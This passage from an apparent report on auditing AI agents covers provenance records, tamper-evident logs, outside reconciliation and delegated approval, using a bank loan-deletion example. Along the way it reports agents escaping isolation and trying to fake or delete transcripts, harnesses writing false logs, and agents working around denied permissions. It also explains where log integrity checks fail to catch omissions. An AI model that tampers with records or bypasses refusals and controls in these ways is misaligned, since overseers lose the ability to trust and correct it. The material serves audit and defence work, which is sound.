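Shah and Kathrotia built software that writes these records and timed it 20,000 times. Seven of the eight kinds of record had median delays of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds. Records of summaries took 81.6 microseconds because the software had to compare identifiers before and after. At that slower rate, 1,000 records would add about 0.08 seconds to a run, far less than the model would normally take.

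The records averaged 524 bytes, so 1,000 of them would take up about half a megabyte. A company with a million runs of 1,000 records each day would collect about half a terabyte daily. Records can be this small because they hold identifiers and digital fingerprints and leave the full text in another store, which could be much larger. If each of 1,000 model calls had a 400-kilobyte prompt, saving every prompt whole would take 400 megabytes. Saving each new piece of text once and pointing to it afterwards would take far less space.

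Archiving screenshots adds more overhead. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that it takes hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes for 1,000 steps. The microsecond figures also exclude the extra model calls that some checks need, for example to judge whether a summary has preserved an instruction in different words.

The team also planted faults in 120 runs and tried to trace each fault to the step where it began. With the full records, they found the right step in 98.3% of runs. Without the links between input and output text, the share fell to 48.3%. This supports recording the links, but Shah and Kathrotia designed both the records and the faults, and the faults were of kinds the records cover, so real failures may be harder to trace.

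### OpenTelemetry for AI agents

Records from different harnesses are easier to combine if they share a format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common formats for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with its start and end. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows how spans form a tree for an AI agent. The top span covers the whole request, and the spans below it cover each model call and tool call.

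The conventions specify names for spans and fields so that different programs can read them. An earlier version of the rules for agents, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, already had fields for an AI agent's name, identifier, version, conversation and model. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the current conventions also cover planning and memory operations. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI agents.

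The default settings would be a problem for the credit officer. According to OpenTelemetry, prompts and tool arguments can contain sensitive data, so the software leaves them out unless someone turns content capture on. A default trace of the clean-up would show that the agent had run a tool and how long it took, but not the loan number or the instruction.

Even with content capture on, a tree of spans shows which operation started which but, unlike a provenance graph, need not show how data passed between them. The deletion and the calculation could appear as two separate branches, with nothing to show that the deletion changed the table the calculation read. Shah and Kathrotia found that OpenTelemetry's spans lack labels for the trustworthiness of sources, records of what a summary dropped, and the lineage of merged memories. In their test, spans of this kind led to the right step in only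 10.8% of the faulty runs. A bank could add the missing fields itself, because the fuller records can also be sent as spans.

The conventions are also still changing. Wang reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that as of 21 August they had the status "Development" and no official release there. A bank that keeps traces for years should record which version of the conventions it used, or a later reader may misread the fields.

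Adoption has continued anyway. In October 2026, Anthropic added a public test version of OpenTelemetry export to its platform for Claude-based agents (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). Each additional system for building agents needs its own recording code, which takes engineers a lot of time to write. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents do much of this work. The agents study a system, propose a plan and write the code. A separate program checks the resulting records against the conventions, and engineers review the plan and the code.

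### Labels on files and database rows

A trace stays in the monitoring system, while the €775m report goes to people who may never see that system. The provenance remains useful only if something connects the report to its record.

The bank could put the whole record inside the file. Dublin Core, an organisation for metadata standards, explains that PROV can be written in common formats such as XML and JSON-LD. Anyone who received the file would then also receive its history, including any prompts, which might contain customers' details. A safer design puts only an identifier in the file and keeps the full record in a store with controlled access. PROV-AQ, a separate W3C note, covers ways to find and query provenance.

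System A could add a column that stores, for each loan, the identifier of the tool call that last changed it. The officer could use that identifier to find the agent's version, its prompt and the unit responsible for the agent. This fails for the €25m loan, because deleting the row also deletes the identifier. The bank could have the system keep deleted rows and mark them as deleted, or write a separate entry that names the loan, the delete call and the time. Such an entry could use PROV's wasInvalidatedBy relation.

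Labels also get lost in ordinary use. A program that adds up loans drops their identifiers from the total unless someone designed it to keep them, and an officer who copies €775m into an email doesn't copy its label with it. A fingerprint of the original file can help if the file has lost only its label, because the bank can recalculate the fingerprint and look it up. This doesn't work after even a small edit, which changes the fingerprint, or for a number copied out of the file, which has no fingerprint.

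Systems that receive data from AI agents could refuse anything without an identifier for its provenance record, or mark it as having no known source. Some systems already reject a loan without a borrower's number in a similar way. The identifier alone would not show that the provenance record is genuine and complete.

The record also has to last as long as the data. Shah and Kathrotia make this point about an agent's memory, where the history behind a note must survive as long as the note does. If the bank keeps the exposure report for seven years but the agent's records for only ninety days, an officer who follows the identifier after six months will find nothing.

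## Integrity and completeness of agent logs

The credit officer can follow an identifier from the €775m report to the agents' log, but the log will help only if it includes the deletion and nobody has altered it since. A log has integrity if its entries are still as the harness wrote them, and it is complete if it has an entry for every event that should have one.

A log can have either property without the other. If an engineer changes the loan number in the entry for the delete call, the log still covers every event but has lost its integrity. If the harness never recorded the delete call, the log is incomplete, but it still has integrity as long as the other entries are unchanged.

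An entry can also lack details an auditor needs. For example, the default OpenTelemetry trace leaves out the loan number. *Auditable Agents* (2026) therefore measures separately whether an action appears in the record and whether the record has enough detail to reconstruct it.

According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents use a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. Agents have also tried to alter their own records. In 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test escaped their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) reports that independent investigators found attempts to fake, edit or delete transcripts.

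### Hash chains

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and a changed text gives a different one for all practical purposes. A hash chain links the entries of a log by including the previous fingerprint in each new one:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is entry i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. The chain starts from an agreed value, h₀. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every entry up to that point.

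Suppose the exposure log has four entries: the agents list the loans (e₁), delete the €25m loan (e₂), calculate the total (e₃) and send the report (e₄). If someone rewrites e₂ as a harmless read, the recalculated h₂ no longer matches the stored one. Replacing h₂ makes h₃ wrong, and replacing h₃ makes h₄ wrong. A person who controls the log can recalculate all three and produce a valid chain. But if an outside auditor already has a copy of the original h₄, the new one will not match it.

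Now suppose the harness never recorded the deletion. It builds a shorter chain from the other three entries:

k₁ = H(h₀ ‖ e₁)

k₂ = H(k₁ ‖ e₃)

k₃ = H(k₂ ‖ e₄)

The auditor receives k₃ the same day. Six months later the auditor recalculates the chain and gets k₃ again, because nobody has changed the three entries. The check passes even though the deletion is still missing from the log.

### Signatures and checkpoints

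A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key signed a text. It can expose false entries added by an outsider who doesn't have the key. But if the team that operates the agents holds the key, the team can rewrite the log and sign it again.

A checkpoint is a copy of the log's latest fingerprint, kept by another party. It makes changes to earlier entries detectable, but later entries stay unprotected until the next checkpoint. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) describes a log for a machine that is only sometimes in contact with a trusted one. The two machines start with a shared secret key. After each entry, the logging machine replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old key. An intruder who takes over later can't recover the old keys, so can't forge earlier entries. The intruder can still delete entries, but the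 trusted machine will detect this at the next contact. No method can protect entries written after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what the machine records.

Somebody also has to compare the checkpoints. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a design in which the log's operator signs a checkpoint after every event, and auditors demand proof that each new checkpoint extends the earlier ones. This exposes an operator who rolls the log back and continues with a different version. Arranging the fingerprints in a tree cuts the proof that one event belongs to a log of 80 million events from 800 megabytes to 3 kilobytes. The design still relies on clients to submit their events correctly.

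A dishonest operator might show different logs to different auditors. *NovaFabric* (2026) addresses this by having several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested such protections on a simulated agent log of 10,000 events, tampering with it at ten positions. A chain without outside checkpoints exposed every change of order and nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the last entry, because no later fingerprint depended on it, and every fork, where two versions of the log continue from the same beginning. With outside checkpoints, the system detected all the tampering. It added about 48 microseconds per event, so processing time is hardly a reason to leave a log unprotected.

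| Protection | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | A changed entry followed by the old fingerprints | A chain recalculated from the changed entry onwards |
| Signature | Entries from someone without the key | False entries signed by the key's holder |
| Checkpoint held by another party | Any change to entries before the checkpoint | Changes to entries since the last checkpoint |
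| Checkpoints signed by several witnesses | Different logs shown to different auditors | Collusion among the witnesses |

None of these protections can detect a deletion that the harness never recorded.

### Three verdicts in an email case

Zhao asks what an auditor may conclude when records could be missing. Before reading any records, the auditor fixes the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records with their writers, and the rule for reaching a verdict. A claim that every action met a policy can then receive one of three verdicts:

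- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one action broke the policy.
- Supported: there is evidence that the records cover every relevant action, and each action complied.
- Undecidable: the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

Zhao constructs an example in which a firm's agent summarizes documents and emails them. The firm says a person approves every external email. Zhao narrows this to a claim an auditor can check: for every external email with an attachment that the agent sent in March 2026, a person approved a grant beforehand. A grant is a permission from a separate authorization system, and here it must name the recipient and the attachment.

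The auditor uses three records: the log the agent writes, the authorization system's record of grants, and the mail gateway's record of deliveries. Every external email has to pass through the gateway.

| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | March claim undecidable | Settings do not show which emails the agent sent |
| All three records agree about one email | This email complied | Three separate writers recorded matching details |
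| A user confirmed an email in the chat window, but the complete grant log has no grant for it | March claim contradicted | The policy requires a grant, and a confirmation is not one |
| The agent's log names no grant for an email, and the grant log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email | The lost log may have contained the grant |
| The agent's signed log shows three emails, and the gateway shows four | Undecidable for the extra email | The account is shared, so a person may have sent it |

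In the last case, the agent's signed log passes every integrity check but may be missing an email. The gateway's records show the discrepancy but not its cause. The agent may have sent the email without logging it, the log may have lost an entry, or a colleague may have used the account. If the gateway also recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could probably tell whether the agent or a colleague sent it.

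Losing the grant log is itself a fault, but it does not show that anyone broke the policy. Zhao would have the auditor report the loss separately.

### Why an operator's own log cannot support the claim

Zhao generalizes the case of the fourth email with a short proof. Zhao assumes that the agent and its team write their own log, and that they may leave out actions but never invent them. Zhao also assumes that an independent writer, such as a gateway run by another team, accurately records everything that passes through it, and that the agent's team can't change those records.

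A "world" is one possible history of the period, including the records it left behind. A rule for reaching verdicts is "sound" if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

The central lemma concerns two worlds with identical records. If the claim is true in one world and false in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. The proof takes three steps:

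1. The rule reads the same records in both worlds, so it returns the same verdict.
2. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim is false.
3. "Contradicted" would be wrong in the world where the claim is true, which leaves only "undecidable".

An auditor who has only the log can't tell whether the bank's agents deleted any loans. The agents might have only listed the loans, calculated the total and sent the report. They might also have deleted the €25m loan, with the harness leaving the deletion out of the log. The log would contain the same three entries in either case.

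The coverage result follows from the lemma. If, in every world, the agent could have taken one more forbidden action without changing the independent records the auditor reads, a sound rule can never return "supported". If the claim is false, that verdict is wrong. If the claim is true, there is another world with the same records and one forbidden, unlogged action, so the lemma rules out that verdict.

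The completeness result also shows that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the operator's own entries don't help detect omitted actions, because these actions change neither the entries nor their checkpoints. In the bank example, the auditor holds the same k₃ in both worlds.

Contradicting a claim is easier because one authenticated email and a complete grant log without a matching grant are enough, no matter how many other records are missing.

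These results depend heavily on the independent writer being honest. If the gateway's staff would remove an entry as a favour to the agent's team, a forbidden email could again leave no independent trace, which is the situation the coverage result starts from. The assumption that the operator never invents entries matters less. Without it, even more histories would be consistent with the same log, so support would be no easier to establish. But an auditor could no longer treat the agent's own entry as proof that an action took place.

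Zhao's conditions are also necessary but not sufficient. For example, an independent gateway log doesn't justify a verdict of "supported" if the agent can send email by another route. The email case is a constructed example, so it doesn't show how often auditors using this method would reach the right verdict.

### The Hearsay experiment

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference between a log's integrity and its truth on working software. The study added a hash chain to a coding harness's log, then made the harness write false logs as it ran. The harness left out something the model had produced in 14 runs and added something the model had never produced in another 14.

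The harness's chain was valid in all 28 runs. The harness had calculated each fingerprint from the false log, so the chain had no later change to detect.

The team had also kept a second log outside the harness. A separate program recorded every request to the model and every reply, as well as the processes that started and the files that changed. By comparing the two logs, the team found all 14 omissions, which appeared only in the outside log, and all 14 fabrications, which appeared only in the harness's log.

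This was an easy test because the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before collecting 84 new runs, then checked each log without seeing its original. They detected 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for fabricated content flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. An earlier set of runs shows why fixing the rules first matters. The researchers detected 109 of 115 alterations in that set, but the check also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs when it allowed only the exceptions they had named in advance. Adding exceptions after reading the logs reduced the 37 to one.

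Careful reading was a poor substitute for the outside log. The AI model that was best at telling altered logs from genuine ones detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5% of the genuine logs. Human readers, judged by the majority view in groups of three, detected 37% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10% of the genuine logs.

The outside log also revealed gaps that nobody had planted. In the 28 runs of one widely used harness, 37 of the 412 tool calls that the model requested were missing from the harness's own log. The harness had rejected 35 of the missing calls, so those 35 probably did no damage, but an investigator might still want to know what the agent attempted.

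Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of 16 systems for running agents. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the system. Three kept a log designed to add entries without overwriting old ones, but each system wrote its own log.

The outside log also has weak points. If a harness gives the model a false test result and logs that same result, the record of model traffic will match the harness's log. The team tried this, and only the separate record of processes revealed the false result. It did so in all 11 runs where there was a failed test to misreport.

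The method also assumes that whoever runs the outside log is honest. As a check, the team obtained the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and every copy matched. When they later added two harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, so a bank might not be able to rely on this check.

All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not hold for bank agents that work for hours. The reason the chain failed still applies to those agents, because it follows from how a chain works, whatever the task.

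### Reconciling an agent log with an outside record

An independent record of an agent's actions comes from a system that neither the agent nor its operating team controls. Suppose an agent changes records in a database that keeps its own change log and is run by a separate team. An auditor can reconcile the database log with the agent log in both directions, much as a bank reconciles its loan records with its ledger.

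The completeness test would reveal the deleted loan, because it starts from the changes that the database log shows for the agents' account.

| What the auditor finds | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| The change is in both logs with the same details | The action happened as recorded |
| Only the database log has the change | The agent log lacks an entry, or someone else used the account |
| Only the agent log has the change | The call failed, the entry is false, or the database log has a gap |
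| Both logs have the change with different details | One log contains an error, or someone altered an entry |

To match the two logs, an auditor needs an identifier for each tool call that appears in both. Both logs should also contain the details that determine the call's effect, such as the loan number. Each agent needs its own account, which would have shown who sent the fourth email in Zhao's case. One call may change many rows, so the auditor should compare the changed rows as well as the number of calls.

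As with the copied ledger, the comparison would reveal no omissions if the database log got its entries from the harness.

A database log also covers only the database. If the agents can send emails and edit files, the bank needs an independent record of those actions too. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate recorders at five points: model calls, tool calls, memory writes, delegation and messages between agents. Each recorder numbers its entries consecutively. If someone removes entry 57, the jump from 56 to 58 shows that an entry is missing. The design is still a proposal, and the numbering would not reveal an action that bypassed all five points.

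### Blockchain anchoring and signed receipts

Some designs store checkpoints on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. This can help when two companies dispute what an agent did and have not agreed on a neutral party to hold the checkpoints. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that storing checkpoints for 100,000 events, one per 100 events, would cost about $6,885 directly on the Ethereum blockchain or $2.30 on a network built on top of it. They think a hash chain and storage that nobody can overwrite are enough for a company's internal audits.

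Anchoring a log doesn't show that it is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals because their recorder can't capture actions that bypass it. Brömme adds that a compromised logging system could suppress the real message and anchor a harmless substitute. If the bank put k₃ on a blockchain, anyone could confirm for years that the three entries were unchanged, but they would not learn about the deletion.

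A signed receipt is the signer's claim that a particular call took place, so its value as evidence depends on who signs it. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that executes the agent's tool calls signs a receipt for each one. The model doesn't have the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call it invented. This helps against false reports by the model, but the operator controls the software and could leave out a receipt.

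In *Verifiability-First Agents*, Gupta (2025) also has software around the tools sign the receipts, and concludes that an agent can't act undetected because every valid call must pass through that software. An auditor would need evidence that every call does pass through it.

Receipts are stronger when the service that receives the call signs them. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. Signing and encrypting took about half a millisecond per call. In the exposure example, system A would issue a receipt for the delete call even if the harness recorded nothing.

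This partly answers the objection, because the receipts are independent records, but the owner may not have all of them. An agent leaves no receipt if it acts through a service that doesn't issue any, and a service could collude with the agent's operator. The public log could return ten receipts when it holds twenty, and each of the ten would pass every check. The owner could download the whole log or query several independent logs, but would find only receipts that a service had published. Figuera reports that no service had adopted the scheme in 2026, and that services have little reason to. A bank could require receipts from its own systems more easily than from outside companies, as long as the agents' team did not control the signing keys.

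Blocking unrecorded routes matters as much as recording the main one. In the 84 runs with rules fixed in advance, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a network whose only exit was through the recording program, and no connection succeeded by another route. The bank could do the same by letting only a gateway change loans in system A and giving the agents no other access to that system. It could then test this by trying to delete a dummy loan without the gateway. If that succeeded, the gateway's log could not be relied on to show every deletion.

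## Authority and responsibility for an agent's actions

Suppose the bank's gateway recorded every deletion, so the credit officer knows that an agent removed the €25m loan. The gateway's entry gives an account, a loan number and a time. The officer still has to find out whether the bank had allowed the agent to delete loans, whether anyone approved this deletion, and who has to correct it.

| Question | Record that could answer it | Possible answer for the deleted loan |
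|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | A log with the agent's own identifier | The clean-up agent |
| Who gave it authority? | A delegation signed by a person | The lending manager, who let it edit system A |
| Who approved this action? | A grant that names the loan | Nobody, because the manager approved only the clean-up as a whole |
| Who answers for the result? | The bank's list of owners for data and agents | The owner of the exposure figure and the unit that runs the agents |

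The manager's name beside the delete call could mean that the manager deleted the loan, approved its deletion or only started the run, and a reader could easily mistake one for another.

### Agent identifiers and authenticated delegation

An agent often works under a person's login. OAuth 2.0 is a common standard that lets one program use another on a person's behalf. According to *AI Identity* (2026), it assumes that the person is present to consent and that permission passes only once, from one program to one service. But agents may act long after the person has left, and may call several services. Companies that use OAuth unchanged therefore tend to let the agent reuse the person's token (a digital pass) or give it a broad, long-lasting key. If the agent deleted the loan using the manager's token, system A would record that the manager deleted it, whereas if the agent used a shared key,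 the system would record only that someone with the key did.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the internet standards body IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force), describes how existing standards could solve this. Under the draft, each agent has exactly one identifier and uses a short-lived credential to prove that it controls that identifier. The language model must never see the credential, because malicious text in the input could trick the model into revealing it. When the agent acts for someone, its token holds both the agent's identifier and the person's.

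The credit officer may look up the identifier six months later, so it should still lead to the same agent. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes identifiers that a platform never reassigns. It also helps to know which model was running. An example token in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) gives the agent's model, version and provider, and the user who delegated the work.

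Authenticated delegation connects the agent to that user. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, define it as instructing an AI system in a way that lets others verify three facts: they are dealing with an AI agent, it acts for a specific person, and that person gave it the necessary permissions. In the bank, it would work like this:

1. The manager signs in with an identity provider, which issues a token describing the manager.
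2. The manager registers the clean-up agent, which has a token of its own.
3. The manager signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.
4. System A checks these tokens before it accepts a call from the agent.

The hard part of delegation is stating what the agent may do. South and colleagues recommend limiting the resources an agent can use, in a format that ordinary software can enforce. Software can enforce "may delete rows from the loan table", but that limit allows the agent to delete valid loans as well as duplicates. "May delete only duplicates" is closer to what the manager wants, but a person or model has to decide what a duplicate is. The delegation could therefore be valid, and the deletion within its limits, even though the loan was not a duplicate. A stricter delegation would let the agent mark suspected duplicates but not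 delete them.

### Approval of exact arguments

A tool call's arguments are the details that determine its effect, such as the loan number. In Zhao's email case, the authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 that the user had approved one recipient and one attachment. Four seconds later, the mail gateway recorded a delivery to the same recipient, with an attachment whose fingerprint matched that of the approved one.

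The bank could handle deletions in a similar way:

1. The clean-up agent asks the authorization server for permission to delete loan 1187 from system A.
2. The server contacts the manager through a separate channel, such as an app on the manager's phone.
3. The manager signs in and approves. The server records a grant with the manager's name, the operation, the loan number and an expiry time.
4. System A checks the grant and rejects a delete call for any other loan.

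Kasselman and colleagues describe the separate channel but note that approvals in the middle of a task may need further design work. One grant could also list ten loan numbers, so the manager would not have to approve each deletion separately.

Many agents instead ask for confirmation in their own chat window and log the click. Under the IETF draft, the click counts as authorization only if it is tied to a grant from the server. The same software asks for confirmation, records the answer and carries out the action, so a fault could produce a record of a click that never happened. The software could also show the manager one loan and delete another. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which the executed action differs from the one the user approved.

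Zhao's proof about unlogged actions also applies to approvals. If only the agent's team recorded the approvals, an auditor can't conclude that a person approved every action. A logged click still has some value. If the manager remembers clicking and confirms which loan was on the screen, the officer has a second source for that approval.

The timing of an approval also matters. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes approvals that could stop an action from those that a system only records after the action. If the manager approved the deletion a minute after it happened, the approval could not have prevented it.

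Kasselman and colleagues also list seven things that audit records must contain at a minimum. For the deletion, they might look like this:

| Minimum content | Entry for the deletion |
|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Clean-up agent |
| Person or system it acted for | Lending manager |
| Resource or tool | System A |
| Action requested and decision | Delete a loan; allowed |
| Time and an identifier that links related records | 14:05:10, run 82 |
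| Security or risk assessment that influenced the decision | Normal |
| Any withdrawal of access, and its cause | None |

By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version, which is unfinished and creates no legal duty. Zhao points out that the seven fields in the new version omit the arguments. The entry above would therefore not have to show which loan the agent deleted. The new version also has no separate field for an approver other than the person the agent acted for, or for the unit accountable for the result. The bank would have to add the arguments and both of these fields.

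### What an approver understands

A grant for loan 1187 shows that someone signed in as the manager and approved its deletion, but not that the manager knew what the loan was.

People often approve agent actions they should have stopped. In one group of the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote their own rules for what an agent could do. The agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task, and the participants had approved 133 of them when asked. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. The reports cover only failures, so they can't be used to estimate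 how often review works.

One reason is approval fatigue, in which users get used to the requests and stop reading them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard it as a core vulnerability. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or pressure to finish rather than trust. But fewer approvals do not always mean less oversight. The Singapore Consensus also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt agents more often.

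An attentive manager could still make the wrong decision about the loan if the request showed only the two similar entries the agent had picked out. They might well look like duplicates, because the evidence that they are different is in the loan contracts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight works only if the person has an independent view of the agent's work. The bank could have the authorization server fetch both contracts and show that the borrower's total would fall from €800m to €775m. The bank should store the grant together with a record of what the manager saw. It could also occasionally add a loan it knows to be valid to a list of suspected duplicates, and check whether the manager notices that the loan doesn't belong there.

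### Two agents and an outside service

Suppose the manager asks a coordinating agent to prepare the borrower's data. The coordinating agent tells the clean-up agent to remove duplicates from system A. The clean-up agent sends the list of loans to another company's matching service, which replies that two loans are the same. The clean-up agent then deletes one of them. The bank could lose track of the authority for that deletion at any of these steps:

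| Step | What could go wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Manager to coordinating agent | The agent uses the manager's login, so the log can't distinguish them | Separate identifiers |
| Coordinating agent to clean-up agent | The log starts with "remove duplicates" and omits the manager's broader request | A record of both agents, the permitted actions and their expiry time |
| Clean-up agent to matching service | The agent passes on a token that also works in system A | A new token that works only for the matching service |
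| Matching service to clean-up agent | The agent treats the answer "duplicate" as permission to delete | A separate grant for the deletion |

*Auditable Agents* describes a similar chain in which the log shows the second agent's call to an outside service but not that the first agent started the task. Software that checks tool calls as they happen has the same weakness. The system tested in the paper recorded which agent made each call, but not everyone who had delegated the work.

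In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose a way to link records across a chain of delegation. In their example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user's agent, the booking agency's agent or the airline's agent could be at fault. In their design, each participant writes its own records, and all the records share an identifier for the task. A delegation record lists the two parties, the scope and any limits, and links to the preceding event. Nobody may remove an earlier participant from the chain. The outside service records the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it.

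Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this fails if a service refuses to keep records or if all the operators collude. A shared identifier can also reveal a customer's activity to other companies, so they suggest replacing the chain with an opaque code when it leaves an organization. Their proposal is an individual draft for the IETF. In April 2026, *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format that carried a verifiable chain of delegation, so for now the bank would have to agree on a format with the matching company.

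### Five dimensions of auditability

*Auditable Agents* sets out five conditions for a sound audit of an agent's action, each corresponding to a question the auditor has to answer.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Possible failure with the deleted loan |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a delete call without the loan number |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier refusal |
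| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether the action followed the rules? | The log has no field for the grant |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The chain stops at the clean-up agent |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | The agents' team can edit the log |

A missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. For example, if the bank requires approval for each loan by number, an auditor can't check compliance using a log that omits loan numbers.

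Lifecycle coverage matters because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* observes, agents by design look for another route when denied permission. Suppose the manager refused to let the clean-up agent delete the loan, and the agent set the loan's balance to zero instead. If the log showed only the balance change, the workaround would look like a routine correction.

The paper's evidence that current systems fall short is partly indirect. It reports 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects, but these are weaknesses that could undermine an audit, not measurements of auditability itself. It also describes a method that hides statistical signals in agents' text so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote each part. With all the agents' names removed, the method attributed only 21.5% to 24.5% correctly. This was far better than the alternatives, whose accuracy was at most 4.2%, but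 much too low to hold anyone responsible.

### Computing shares of responsibility

Hu and colleagues want to divide responsibility for a harm among the parties behind an agent. They start with each party's causal contribution, calculated in the same way as for the colleague's email about duplicates. They then ask whether a reasonably informed party in that role could have foreseen the harm. The share is proportional to:

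causal contribution × foreseeability

Foreseeability is 1 if the party could have foreseen the harm and 0 if not. The shares and a remainder for institutions must add up to 1. The remainder falls on institutions that had the power to close a gap, for example through standards or monitoring, but did not.

Suppose the bank estimated these values for the deletion:

Agents' team: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

Matching company: 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

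Model developer: 0.1 × 0 = 0

The agents' team should then bear twice as much responsibility as the matching company, but the rules do not determine how much is left for institutions. The definition allows shares of 60% and 30%, with 10% left over, or about 67% and 33%, with nothing left.

The full proposal splits each share across dimensions such as law, ethics and professional practice, and gives each dimension a weight. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that browses websites. They link a poor search query to the developer of the agent's search skill, and a detour to an outside search engine to the platform's operator, but they do not calculate either party's share. The example assumes that the developer and the operator should have set tighter limits, which both parties would probably dispute.

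Hu and colleagues agree that causal contribution alone does not settle moral or legal responsibility. They leave foreseeability, authority and obligation to human judgement, and want each industry to set the weights openly so that people can contest them. That could help the bank and the matching company negotiate over the cost of the error, if they accepted the estimates.

The formula still accounts poorly for duties. A colleague who complained about duplicates may have made the deletion more likely, and even foreseen it, without doing anything wrong. The bank's validators had a duty to test the agents' access to system A. If they never did, removing their decisions from the history might change nothing, in which case the formula would put their causal contribution at zero. The institutional remainder could cover their failure, but only after someone had decided that testing was their job.

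The owner of the exposure figure may also have contributed nothing to the deletion, but still has to get the figure corrected. That duty comes from the role the bank assigned, not from working out afterwards who contributed to the error. The bank could assign responsibility for its agents in the same way, by requiring each delegation to name the unit that answers for the agent's work and by refusing to start an agent if no unit is named.

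## Reconstructing what an agent did and why

The bank can decide who is responsible for the deletion before anyone understands it, but the credit officer still has to explain it. That means recovering the sequence of actions that led from the list of loans to the reported total, then finding out why the agent treated two different loans as one.

A complete log, checked against an outside record, can show what happened and in what order, but not which of the events before the deletion made a difference. The bank needs only the sequence to restore the loan, but knowing the cause helps it stop the agent from deleting another valid loan next month. For example, a new instruction might not help if the agent had misread the loan numbers.

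### The decisive step in a failure

Failure attribution means identifying which agent and which step caused a task to fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define it with a thought experiment. Let τ be the record of a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, keep all the earlier steps, and let the later steps adjust. Call the new run τ′. The mistake is a "decisive error" if:

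Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

An error is decisive if correcting it would have made the failed run succeed. If a run contains several decisive errors, the definition refers to the earliest.

The exposure example has at least three candidates. Suppose a coordinating agent wrote the instruction to remove duplicates.

| Candidate | Correction | Reported total | Is it a decisive error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | "Mark suspected duplicates but delete nothing" | €800m | Yes, if the original instruction was a mistake |
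| The deletion | Leave the loan in system A | €800m | Yes |
| The missing check | Compare the total with the ledger and restore the loan | €800m | Only if an agent had the job of checking |

If the instruction was a mistake, it is the decisive error because it came first. But a request to remove duplicates is ordinary, and another agent might have followed it without deleting a valid loan's record. If the lending manager had written the instruction, the deletion would be the decisive error, because the definition covers only agents' actions.

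*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats checks differently. It defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, and it counts an error as recoverable while a later agent has the job of catching it. If one agent invents a fact and a verifying agent fails to notice, the decisive step is the verifying agent's. Under this rule, if the bank had told the reporting agent to compare its total with the ledger and the agent had not done so, the missed check would be the decisive step.

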